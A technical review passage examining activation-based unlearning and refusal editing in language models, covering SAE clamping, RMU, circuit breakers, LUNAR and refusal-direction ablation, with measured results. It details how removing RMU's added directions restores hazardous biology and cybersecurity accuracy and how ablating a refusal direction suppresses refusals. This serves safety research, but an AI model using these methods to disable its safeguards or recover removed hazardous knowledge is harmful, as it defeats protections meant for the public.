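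The result for gemma-2-2b-it is evidence that the effect depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, but off-distribution activations could still be causing a breakdown. Networks are more sensitive to some directions than others, so the original directions might cause a breakdown at a lower strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature whose direction has many close neighbours can change a model's refusals at a much smaller strength than an isolated feature. If biology features have many neighbours, they could be more disruptive than the average random feature.

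The result for gemma-2b-it shows that unrelated directions can produce the same score, but they may lower it in different ways. The original direction might interfere with the model's handling of biology in particular, while a random one causes a general failure.

The two tests used different SAEs at different layers, as well as different models, and a clamp of a given size may be large compared with the activations at one layer and modest at another. The feature selection methods also differed. For gemma-2b-it, the team used gradients to estimate which features contributed most to the correct answer to each question, then dropped those whose clamping harmed unrelated answers. Features chosen this way probably fire on the tokens that matter most for the test questions, where a push in any direction could be enough. Features chosen by how often they fire on documents may fire on less important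 tokens and need a push in a more effective direction. This would reconcile the results, but checking it would require testing both selection methods in both models.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding the direction of a random SAE feature to nearly every token brought refusal rates close to zero, on both safe and unsafe prompts. Adding the direction of a refusal feature instead gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. A random direction could therefore stop the model from refusing, but a relevant one was needed to make it refuse harmful requests. Unlearning tests measure only a loss of ability, so they are especially vulnerable to the same kind of false success.

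### Comparison with RMU

Farrell and colleagues also compared their method with RMU on gemma-2-2b-it and found that the two could reach similar WMDP scores. Clamping harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to harm predictions of web text less. Clamping 10 features raised the loss less than clamping 20 or 50. The team concluded that SAE-based unlearning needed either better SAEs or a better intervention to match RMU.

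On gemma-2b-it, RMU greatly reduced the number of correct biology answers and had little effect on unrelated questions. But the resulting model chose option A 62% of the time, compared with 25% for the original, so much of the fall in accuracy could come from a preference for that letter.

Despite the mixed results, negative clamping became a standard way to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses it to score how well their features support unlearning. If the effect comes mostly from the choice of tokens, a good score may show that an SAE has features that detect biology well, but provide little evidence that their directions represent biological knowledge.

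### Conditional clamping

Later work mostly kept the large push and tried to apply it more selectively. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods, applied at layer 7 of the base model gemma-2-2b. Clamp Prime raises the threshold slightly so that very weak firing doesn't trigger the clamp. Refusal Clamp uses biology features only as triggers. When one fires above the threshold, the method clamps a different feature, which an automated labelling system had associated with refusal.

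| Method | Clamped strength | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy (four subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | none | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | none | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime, 5 features | −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp, 10 trigger features | −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp also tests whether the direction matters. Accuracy fell almost to chance, even though a negative clamp should push the model away from refusing if the label is right, which might be expected to produce more answers to hazardous questions. When the researchers added an optimised string of text to force an answer, both this model and the RMU model produced gibberish. These results are consistent with general disruption and hard to explain as the removal of biological knowledge or as deliberate refusal. The evidence is limited because the label could be wrong and because −500 is far stronger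 than the clamp that changed the answer in the feature 9163 example.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that uses the whole input, rather than each token separately, to determine whether to intervene. It calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. If this share is higher than for 95% of the ordinary texts used for calibration, the method clamps all the selected features at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. A passing mention of a virus in a history text would therefore be less likely to trigger the clamp.

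They tested gemma-2-2b-it on 522 biology questions that it had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. After the intervention it answered 29.6% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% under RMU and 59.2% under the clamping rule of Farrell and colleagues. Under each method, the model kept about 99% of its original accuracy on selected MMLU questions. These figures aren't comparable with the table above, which covers all the WMDP biology questions, including those the model couldn't answer before the intervention.

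The guardrails reduced side effects by applying the push to fewer inputs, but they did not make the push smaller. In the best biology setting, the method clamps 20 features to −500. If their directions were at right angles, the combined push would have a length of 500 × √20 ≈ 2,236. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped features below −100 without checking the whole input, the biology score fell, but so did MMLU accuracy. With the check, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% of its original value.

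Most of the fall in the biology score had occurred by −25, and when 10 or 20 features were clamped, the results changed little between −100 and −500. Normalisation would produce this pattern, because lengthening a vector that already dominates the activation has little further effect. But the pattern is only weak evidence for that explanation, because a score close to chance has little room to fall.

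Muhamed and colleagues give a mathematical reason for their choice of features, but it fits zero ablation better than the negative clamp they use. They assume that the model's output changes in proportion to a feature's strength, f. The expected effect of setting the feature to zero is then proportional to the average of f², which favours features that fire strongly on the forget set. For a clamp to −c, the same assumption gives the average of (f + c)² instead. When c is 500, the feature's natural strength hardly matters, because raising f from 1 to 10 increases (f + c)² by less than 4%, from 251,001 to 260,100, while f² grows by a factor of 100. The assumption also covers only strengths between zero and the feature's normal value, so it gives no reason to expect a proportional response at −500.

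### Avoiding the large push

Other researchers have tried to find better features. *LLM Neurosurgeon* (Patil, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used feature clamping to remove chosen topics from the larger Gemma 2 9B. According to *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026), this method replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, and so discards ε as well. Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing the activation in their own models harmed performance on text that should have been unaffected, even before they removed any feature, so they edit the original activation instead.

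SCALPEL addresses a weakness in how SAEs learn. An ordinary SAE reduces its training loss mostly by reproducing whatever varies most in the activations, and narrow facts contribute little to that variation. In one Qwen model, the three main directions of background activity had about 329 times the variance of the three main directions left in the forget-set activations after removing that background. SCALPEL adds a training objective that favours features shared by many rewordings of the same facts and absent from other text.

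At run time, SCALPEL subtracts αfd, which changes a feature's strength from f to (1 − α)f. Zero ablation is α = 1, and α = 8 would change a strength of 2 to −14. SCALPEL can therefore push strengths below zero, but it pushes a weakly firing feature only a little. Farrell and colleagues had also tried multiplying strengths by a negative number and found that this caused more side effects than clamping them to a fixed value. Better features may make proportional edits more practical.

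Zehavi and colleagues tested this on facts about fictional authors, using three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They tuned each method using the average probability of the correct answer on questions the model should still answer, minus the average probability on questions it should forget. For Qwen, the best score was 0.073 with an ordinary SAE, 0.526 with SCALPEL, and 0.531 with RMU. Since the ordinary SAE and SCALPEL used the same kind of edit, the difference suggests that poor features were a large part of the problem. It doesn't show that SCALPEL's edits stay within the normal range, because the search for the best α started from values as high as 32.

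*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a method that avoids pushing activations off-distribution. ARIA uses a simple classifier, trained on SAE features, to detect when a model is answering a question about the forbidden subject, and then replaces the response with "I don't know." This suppresses the output without needing to disable the computation behind it. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from about 32% to 0% in both models tested, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. The 0% score is well below chance only because "I don't know" never counts as correct.

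ARIA's results depend almost entirely on the quality of its classifier, which can pick up the wrong cue. The team traced some false alarms on harmless questions to features for the style of the answers. One feature responded to confident opening phrases, which were common in the cybersecurity examples but had little to do with cybersecurity.

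## What does RMU do inside the model?

RMU trains a few early layers to add a large, nearly constant vector to the residual stream whenever the text is about a forbidden subject. The later layers keep their original weights but receive input they can't use. Negative clamping does something similar with an SAE feature and extra code at run time, whereas RMU changes the model's weights so that they both detect the subject and add the vector.

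### The two-part loss

Li and colleagues train the model on forget-set and retain-set texts together. For each token t, M(t) is the activation of the model in training at a chosen layer ℓ, and M₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer. Training reduces the loss L:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

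Here u is a random unit vector and c is the length of the target. The first term is smallest when every forget-set token has the activation c·u, and the second is smallest when activations on ordinary text haven't changed. α weights the second term.

For the chat model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. If a forget-set activation starts with norm 3, at a right angle to u, its squared distance from the target is 3² + 6.5² ≈ 51. Moving a retain-set activation by 0.2 adds 1,200 × 0.2² = 48 to the loss, almost as much. Training can therefore reduce the total loss substantially only by finding a change that affects forget-set text and almost nothing else.

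Training changes only the MLP blocks of layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. In Zephyr, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, these are layers 5, 6 and 7, and the 24 layers after them are unchanged. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions still fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy only fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Since the later layers are unchanged, any knowledge that RMU removes must have been in the three retrained blocks.

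### Why "noise" is a loose description

RMU's target is a single vector, drawn once before training and the same for every token of every text on a subject, so it isn't noise, which would vary from one token or training step to the next. Researchers still often say that RMU injects noise, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises its push as unstructured.

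The vector is also less random than it sounds. Li and colleagues draw each coordinate between 0 and 1 and then rescale the vector to length 1, so no coordinate is negative. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, because the average product of two independent coordinates is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3. Two vectors drawn evenly from all directions would have a cosine similarity close to 0.

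Training can fail if the target changes at each step. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr to add a random vector to its activations on hazardous text. With one fixed vector, average WMDP accuracy on biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at each training step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. The researchers attribute this to updates towards conflicting targets cancelling out. With a squared-distance loss, the best response to many different targets is their average, and vectors drawn evenly from all directions average to zero.

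This would also explain a result in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method related to RMU. Training with a new random vector at each step worked when all the vector's coordinates were positive and failed when they were centred on zero. Positive vectors have a non-zero average, so they pull the activations in a consistent direction even when the vector changes at each step.

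The direction RMU steers activations towards doesn't need to represent a concept. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' method used a direction intended to represent a novice's knowledge. When they replaced it with a random vector of the same length, the method worked just as well, and they concluded that the effect came from the increase in norm. In a larger model, Yi-34B, activation norms on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps. They stayed close to normal on harmless text about related subjects, even though the retain loss didn't include that text. These results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of an unfamiliar direction, because the novice and random vectors were both long.

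### Removing the added direction

Arditi and Chughtai (2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*) spent a few days studying how RMU had changed Zephyr. They gave hazardous questions to the original model and to the RMU version released by Li and colleagues, then compared the activations at each prompt's last token. From the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7, the two models' activations pointed in very different directions, and the norm of the RMU model's activations rose sharply. The RMU model's answers were gibberish, such as "The" followed by many line breaks.

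Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU floods the residual stream with what they call junk. They found one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity by averaging the difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's on hazardous prompts. They then removed both directions from the RMU model's activations by directional ablation. Most answers became coherent again, and the activations looked more like the original model's. On WMDP, the ablation closed about 71% of the accuracy gap between the two models for biology and about 45% for cybersecurity.

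With the directions removed, some of the RMU model's answers were fluent but still wrong. For one question, the original model named a mutation, but the RMU model replied that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai therefore divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which disappears when the directions are removed, and a deep part, which remains.

The recovery also shows that RMU leaves much of the original content of the activations in place and adds a vector to it. RMU therefore does not fully minimize its forget loss, which reaches zero only if every token has the same activation. That would overwrite everything the earlier layers had computed, so removing the junk direction after layer 7 would leave nothing for the later layers to use, and accuracy would not have returned. Adding a vector is probably easier to learn than overwriting, because a block's output is added to whatever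 the residual stream already contains. To overwrite that content, the three retrained blocks would have to cancel something different for each token.

### How deep is the deep part?

Łucki and colleagues repeated the ablation with a separate direction for each layer. On their version of the biology test, the original Zephyr scored 64.4% and the RMU model 29.9%. Removing a single direction throughout the network had raised the RMU model's score to 54.2%, but removing a different one at each layer raised it to 64.7%. Removing them at layers 5, 6 and 7 alone recovered all the lost accuracy. For cybersecurity, the layer-by-layer method raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%, closing about 93% of the gap to the original's 42.6%.

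These experiments left the weights unchanged, and each direction was an average over many texts, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers to more than a thousand separate questions. Most of what Arditi and Chughtai called deep unlearning therefore seems to have been distortion that their single direction per subject didn't capture. Retraining also recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Arditi and Chughtai had a different guess about the deep part. Each neuron in an MLP block has input weights that determine when it fires and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output vectors. They suggested that RMU had turned the output vectors of neurons that fire on hazardous text towards the junk direction, so the model lost whatever those neurons used to contribute. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

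Łucki and colleagues' results make a complete loss of those contributions unlikely. Suppose a neuron's output vector was w before training. If RMU changed it to w + k·u, for some large k, deleting the direction u restores almost all of w. If RMU replaced w with k·u, deleting u leaves nothing. Near-complete recovery fits the first case better, in which RMU adds a distortion to the neuron's old output. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's biology score to 54.0% by zeroing 0.9% of its weights, chosen because they mattered for the hazardous text but not for MMLU. These weights were apparently helping to produce the distortion.

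There is weaker evidence that the model uses its own knowledge of a subject to trigger the junk. In work for an undergraduate thesis, duahaulaplanh (2026, *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*) applied RMU to Gemma 2 2B and looked for the SAE features that contributed most to the junk direction. These were general features for things like programming and statistics in the original model, but after RMU they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. This fits the idea that neurons which respond to biology now write the junk, but it doesn't show that this is all they do.

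The thesis also reports that removing one direction shared by both subjects closed 74.2% of the gap for biology and 65.8% for cybersecurity, while removing a random direction at a right angle to it had almost no effect. The two subjects' junk directions have cosine similarities above 0.8 at many layers, which the thesis treats as evidence of a common mechanism. But if the targets came from Li and colleagues' recipe, even two independent draws should have a similarity of about 0.75.

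### One token switches the distortion on

The forget loss covers every token in a hazardous text, including words like "the" that are harmless on their own. The retrained blocks can push such a word's activation towards the target only if that activation already contains information about the surrounding text. In these models, attention supplies that information only from earlier tokens, so the distortion should begin at the first token that reveals the subject and continue from there.

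Łucki and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared the activations of every pair of tokens in a biology question. At layer 7 of the RMU model, the activations of the first 22 tokens were only moderately similar. From the 23rd token, "vir", which begins a longer word, the activations had cosine similarities above 0.8, except for a few formatting markers near the end. The original model showed no such change. This comparison covers only one question, but they also found that the RMU model was very sensitive to particular words in conversation. Across many texts, the activations for WMDP questions and those for Wikipedia were almost completely separate when plotted along two directions.

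A similarity of 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the push's size. If the tokens' own contents are unrelated to one another and at right angles to the shared vector, the shared vector must be twice as long as each token's own content. After normalisation, that content enters the next block at about 45% of its usual strength. This is a large disturbance, but much of the content is still there, which is consistent with the ablation results.

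At layers 20 and 31, the average similarity had fallen to about 0.3. The later layers had evidently made the tokens more distinct, but the model's output was still gibberish. So activations can differ from token to token without the differences being useful.

Generated text often broke down gradually. One reply began with sensible advice, then misspelled "sanitizer" as "sananitizer", and ended in repeated fragments. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which each word about the subject causes more distortion in the next. Giving the model the beginning of a correct answer didn't stop the breakdown. The subject triggers the distortion regardless of the user's intent, so RMU can also degrade answers to harmless questions.

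### Scaling the target to the activation

If most of a model's input is the same vector for every hazardous question, the model should have little basis for preferring one next token to another. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested whether RMU lowers confidence in this way. They asked Zephyr 3,260 WMDP questions, let it generate 30 tokens for each answer, and recorded the highest score it gave any next token at each step. After RMU, these scores were lower and varied less.

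The researchers also give a mathematical argument. They assume that every forget-set activation is c·u plus a small random error, and calculate how this error spreads through the later layers to the output scores. They suggest that a larger c could make the scores more random. But because of normalisation, a longer activation makes the next block less sensitive to a given error, so the scores should become closer to constant as c grows. This would fit the tighter clustering. The measurement supports the claim that confidence falls, but does little to explain why.

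Raising c lowered WMDP accuracy further and aligned the activations more closely with u, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy more. The best value depends on the layer, since activation norms grow from layer to layer. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues found that with c = 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the norms of the forget-set activations started below 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already above 6.5 and barely changed.

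Their solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the original activation's norm:

target = β · ‖M₀(t)‖ · u

With β = 5, the target is always five times as long as the activation it replaces. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU. Cybersecurity accuracy was 26.5% instead of 28.8%, and MMLU accuracy was 55.0% instead of 56.8%. The gap in biology accuracy was larger in the later layers, where Adaptive RMU scored an average of 15.6 percentage points lower.

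These results don't show whether a short target could also disable the model. When c was too small, training failed to move the activations to the target, so the experiments didn't test how the later layers respond to a short activation in the direction u. The same failure may explain why Zou and colleagues couldn't get RMU's loss to converge. They applied their losses at layers 10 and 20 and describe the fixed target they tried as a unit vector, which would be shorter than most activations there.

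### Three other destinations

In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of RMU's developers wondered whether it should count as unlearning at all, and thought that "circuit breaking" might be a better name. Circuit breakers are Zou and colleagues' method for stopping harmful output in general. They do not give the activation a particular destination. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(M₀(t), M(t)))

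where cos is cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the new activation is at a right angle to the original one, or beyond. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Its weight starts at zero and rises during training, while the weight of the first term falls by half, until the two are equal.

For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues often trained on harmful replies without the requests. Across a range of attempts to get around its safeguards, the resulting Llama 3 8B model complied with 3.8% of harmful requests on average, compared with 38.1% before this training. Its score on a test of conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00.

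Cosine similarity ignores length, so this loss doesn't directly reward longer activations. But Zou and colleagues found that norms often increased dramatically when the circuit breakers took effect. This is probably because the residual stream carries the original activation forward, so a vector added at a right angle has to be much longer than the original to bring the cosine similarity close to zero. A model can also reach a right angle by cancelling the original activation, but it would need a different correction for each token.

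Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead aim for a state that the model already enters when it can't answer. They collect reference prompts that the model declines, either because they are harmful or because they ask about things that don't exist, such as an invented country. The target for a forget-set activation h is

h + (average reference activation − average forget-set activation)

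Training usually changes only the output matrix of a single MLP block, and the researchers apply the formula to that block's output instead of the whole residual stream. They choose the layer that yields replies most like a plain statement of ignorance and least like a warning about danger. When they asked one LUNAR model for a date in a fictional contract, it replied that it could not determine the date.

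The formula moves the average forget-set activation to the average reference activation. Individual activations may still be unnatural, because each h keeps its own difference from the average, and real reference activations may vary in other ways. Adding a constant vector also preserves the information in h. Shen and colleagues say they want to imitate a model retrained without the data, and they expect such a model to say that it can't answer. But when they asked their own retrained model about the contract, it gave a made-up date.

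Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues replace RMU's random vector with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. They train a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones and use its weights as a unit vector v. In the version they call representational addition, the target is h + c·v.

| Method | Target for a forget-set activation h | Behaviour on that text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | One fixed random vector of length c | Gibberish |
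| Adaptive RMU | The same, but β times as long as h | Low accuracy |
| Circuit breakers | Any activation at a right angle to h | Harmful reply breaks down |
| LUNAR | h, shifted by the difference between two averages | Fluent statement of ignorance |
| Representational addition | h plus c times a concept direction | Low accuracy |

In these two models, the choice of direction affected side effects much more than the loss of WMDP accuracy. In Zephyr, a truth direction lowered average WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2%, and a random one lowered it to 25.6%. The truth direction also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, compared with 38.4% for the random one. Llama 3 8B refused every harmless instruction in one test set after training with a refusal direction, but only 4.8% after training with a random one. Its WMDP accuracy was similar in both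 cases, at 31.8% and 34.0%.

Adding the same concept vectors at run time changed truthfulness but never lowered WMDP accuracy without also lowering MMLU accuracy. The selectivity comes from training, which teaches the network when to add the vector. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Does the activation have to leave its normal range?

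LUNAR shows that a model can withhold an answer and still write coherently, so withholding an answer doesn't require breaking the later computation. But Shen and colleagues scored the words of the model's replies, and a refusal gets a good score even if the model could still pick out the right answer. WMDP is a stricter test because it compares the probabilities of the four options, regardless of whether the model would have refused. A low WMDP score would be better evidence that LUNAR had disabled the model's ability to pick out the right answer.

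Adding a vector in a familiar concept direction can still produce a very unfamiliar activation if the vector is long enough. In the experiment with a fixed random vector, the activations on WMDP questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with the original ones. If the added vector was at a right angle to the original activation, it must have been about nine times as long as that activation. Adding a truth direction at that strength would also take the activation far outside its normal range.

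Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues' other method, representational ablation, may move activations much less. Its target is h − c(h·v)v. When c is 1, this is ordinary directional ablation, which slightly shortens the activation. A larger c reverses the component along v. Ablating the truth direction lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy to 32.9%, while ablating a random direction lowered it only to 50.2%. The random direction probably had little effect because an activation with 4,096 coordinates typically has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction.

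This is the best sign among these experiments that a model can lose access to hazardous knowledge without a very large shift in its activations, though the size of the shift depends on c. Ablating the truth direction was also less selective than adding it. Ablation reduced MMLU accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, while addition reduced it by 3.5 points and lowered WMDP accuracy further.

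## Do edits to the refusal direction work by the same mechanism?

Edits to a model's refusal direction may not work by the same mechanism as RMU and negative clamping, though researchers often group them together because they all change behaviour through the activations. An edit along the refusal direction can leave an activation that the later layers process normally, so the model answers fluently instead of refusing. This depends on where the edit puts the activation, and some refusal edits push activations far off-distribution.

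### Subtracting the direction and deleting it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, using a token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. If these averages are μ₊ and μ₋, the difference of means is r = μ₊ − μ₋, and the refusal direction is the unit vector v = r/‖r‖. They compared three edits:

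- Addition: h′ = h + r
- Subtraction: h′ = h − r
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Adding the refusal direction moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. The models then refused harmless requests coherently, as they would normally refuse harmful ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. RMU's added direction, by contrast, usually produces gibberish.

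Subtraction moves the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one, which is in-distribution. But it also moves harmless activations by the same amount, to the far side of their own average, where activations from real text rarely fall. Ablation sets every activation's component along v to zero. In Arditi and colleagues' plots of Gemma 7B activations, both edits moved the harmful activations towards the harmless ones, but subtraction pushed the harmless activations far off-distribution, while ablation displaced them much less.

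The models' losses show the same difference. The table gives the loss on replies that each unedited model had written to harmless instructions.

| Model | Unedited | Ablation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.380 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.169 |

Gemma 7B assigned the next token a geometric mean probability of 82% before any edit, 80% after ablation and 52% after subtraction. Across all 13 models, ablation raised the loss, which is the negative log of this mean, by at most 0.07, while subtraction raised it by 0.10 to 0.60. Subtraction also did worse than ablation on web text in every model. On a set of replies that the models hadn't written, the results were mixed, and four of the five Llama models had a slightly lower loss after subtraction than after ablation.

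Ablation had an advantage in this comparison. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction from many candidates, taken from different layers and tokens, and rejected any whose ablation noticeably changed next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They set no such limit for subtraction. Ablation's small side effects therefore come partly from how they chose the direction.

Ablation also changed most test scores little, lowering them by less than one percentage point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the ablated version suggested motives for a cover-up. Both replies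 were fluent, so ablation had changed which learned behaviour the model used without breaking the computation.

### Why zero may not be neutral

Ablation can only shorten an activation, so it can't drown out the rest of the signal as a large added vector can. If κ is the cosine similarity between h and v, normalisation after ablation strengthens the rest of the activation by a factor of 1/√(1 − κ²). When κ is 0.3, this is an increase of about 5%, whereas the push of norm 200 in the earlier example weakened the original signal by a factor of ten.

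The weak point of ablation is its choice of zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that a component of zero need not mean that a behaviour is absent. Natural activations often lie far from the origin, and ordinary text may have a large component along v whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. The degree of refusal would then be an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The corrected edit puts back the average component of harmless activations:

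h′ = h − (h·v)v + (μ₋·v)v

In this hypothetical example, which covers only the component along v, the standard deviation is 1 within each class. The harmful average is always 8 above the harmless average, but the position of zero relative to them varies.

| Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless average after subtraction | Both averages after ablation | Distance from ablated value to harmless average |
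|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −7 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 4 | −12 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 38 | 22 | 0 | 30 |

In the first row, ablation puts every activation within one standard deviation of the harmless average, so later layers should handle them well. In the second row, ablation puts every activation at zero, halfway between the classes, so the model may still treat harmful requests as harmful, and harmless activations move too. In the third row, ablation puts every activation 30 standard deviations from the harmless average. Subtraction would be gentler there because it moves harmless activations by only 8 standard deviations. The corrected edit puts every activation at the harmless average in all three rows.

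Marshall and colleagues found a case that resembles the third row. Hermes Eagle is a chat model from the RWKV family, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It produced strings of digits and word fragments under plain ablation but coherent text under corrected ablation. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. At any one layer, plain and corrected ablation differ only by a constant vector, so the nonsense probably came from where plain ablation put the activations, not from the information it deleted. The evidence is thin because the researchers illustrate the effect with a single prompt and report that a poor choice of layer can also produce nonsense.

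### When ablation breaks the computation

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, study the same problem after the last layer, where they can calculate an edit's effect exactly. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so ablation changes the scores for the next token from ℓ to a positive multiple of

ℓ − √d · κ · f

where d is the number of coordinates and f is a fixed list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The list f therefore determines which tokens ablation affects, and κ determines how strongly. The sign of κ matters too, because reversing it swaps the tokens that ablation favours with those it disfavours. Harmless text escapes only if its κ is close to zero. But last-layer activations share a large common component, so a refusal direction that overlaps with this component has a substantial κ on all kinds of text.

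In Llama 3.2 3B, κ averaged −0.28 on harmless prompts and 0.32 on harmful ones, so zero is about halfway between them. As the second row of the example suggests, ablation changed many harmless answers, but 86% of replies to harmful requests still began with a refusal.

In Gemma 2 9B, half of the replies collapsed into repetition. Dang and Ngo divided the spread of the added term √d · κ · f across the vocabulary by the spread of the model's own scores. The ratio was about 1.03 for this model and at most 0.90 for every other combination of model and direction, where collapse was rare. Once the ratio passes 1, the fixed term outweighs the text's contribution, and the same few tokens score highest at every step. When Dang and Ngo removed the common component from the direction before ablating, only 1% of replies collapsed. Only one model crossed the threshold, so its exact position is uncertain.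 The failure is still the same kind that RMU causes, in that a constant vector dominates, even though this edit was a deletion.

These results don't contradict the mild side effects that Arditi and colleagues found, because their study excluded directions from the last fifth of each model's layers. It also tested the first generation of Gemma models, not Gemma 2.

Correcting the average doesn't always preserve harmless answers. Dang and Ngo tried applying Marshall and colleagues' correction after the last layer. In the three models where the refusal direction overlapped most with the common component, the share of harmless answers that were substantially rewritten was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with this correction than with Dang and Ngo's own method. The correction gives harmless activations the right average component along v, but it erases the natural variation around that average.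 If v overlaps with the common component, some of this variation is unrelated to refusal.

Refusal rates can't distinguish a change of behaviour from a breakdown, because gibberish doesn't contain a refusal. Classifiers for harmful text can also be unreliable on gibberish. One standard classifier labelled 1.7% of the collapsed replies from Gemma 2 9B as harmful and another labelled 98.3%, although the two gave similar results on fluent replies.

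The word "ablation" can also mean a much larger edit. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studies refusals on political subjects by replacing the activation h with h − α(h·v)v, with α between 2 and 20 in one model. At α = 1 this is ordinary ablation, but at α = 20 a component of 2 along v becomes −38. To check whether any large disturbance would reduce refusals, the study also ablates directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction. Controls like these are especially important when α is well above 1.

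### One refusal direction or several?

There is evidence against the simplest account, in which a model has one refusal direction that acts as a switch. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions, and requests that assume the model has a body. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

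Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, a direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one from safety refusals produced warnings about harm. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues compare most fully, several directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. But adding random SAE features had a much weaker effect, so the refusals weren't just a response to a large change in the activations.

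Different directions may act alike because each is a different mixture of SAE features that includes the same core. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that fire across all the kinds of refusal, along with many that are specific to one style or subject. The directions differed more under ablation. Most directions calculated from one kind of refusal had little effect on a mixed set of refusals when ablated, whereas a direction calculated from all 11 kinds had a broad effect.

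In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors so that any combination with non-negative weights would control refusal. These combinations form a cone, and they found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Performance worsened as they added dimensions, and it worsened faster in small models than in large ones.

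Two perpendicular directions need not be independent. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at the layer of the edit, but later layers compute new components from what remains. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction throughout a network, the activations in later layers also had less of the other. They therefore searched for directions whose ablation barely changes each other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several, though each new one affected refusal less than those before it.

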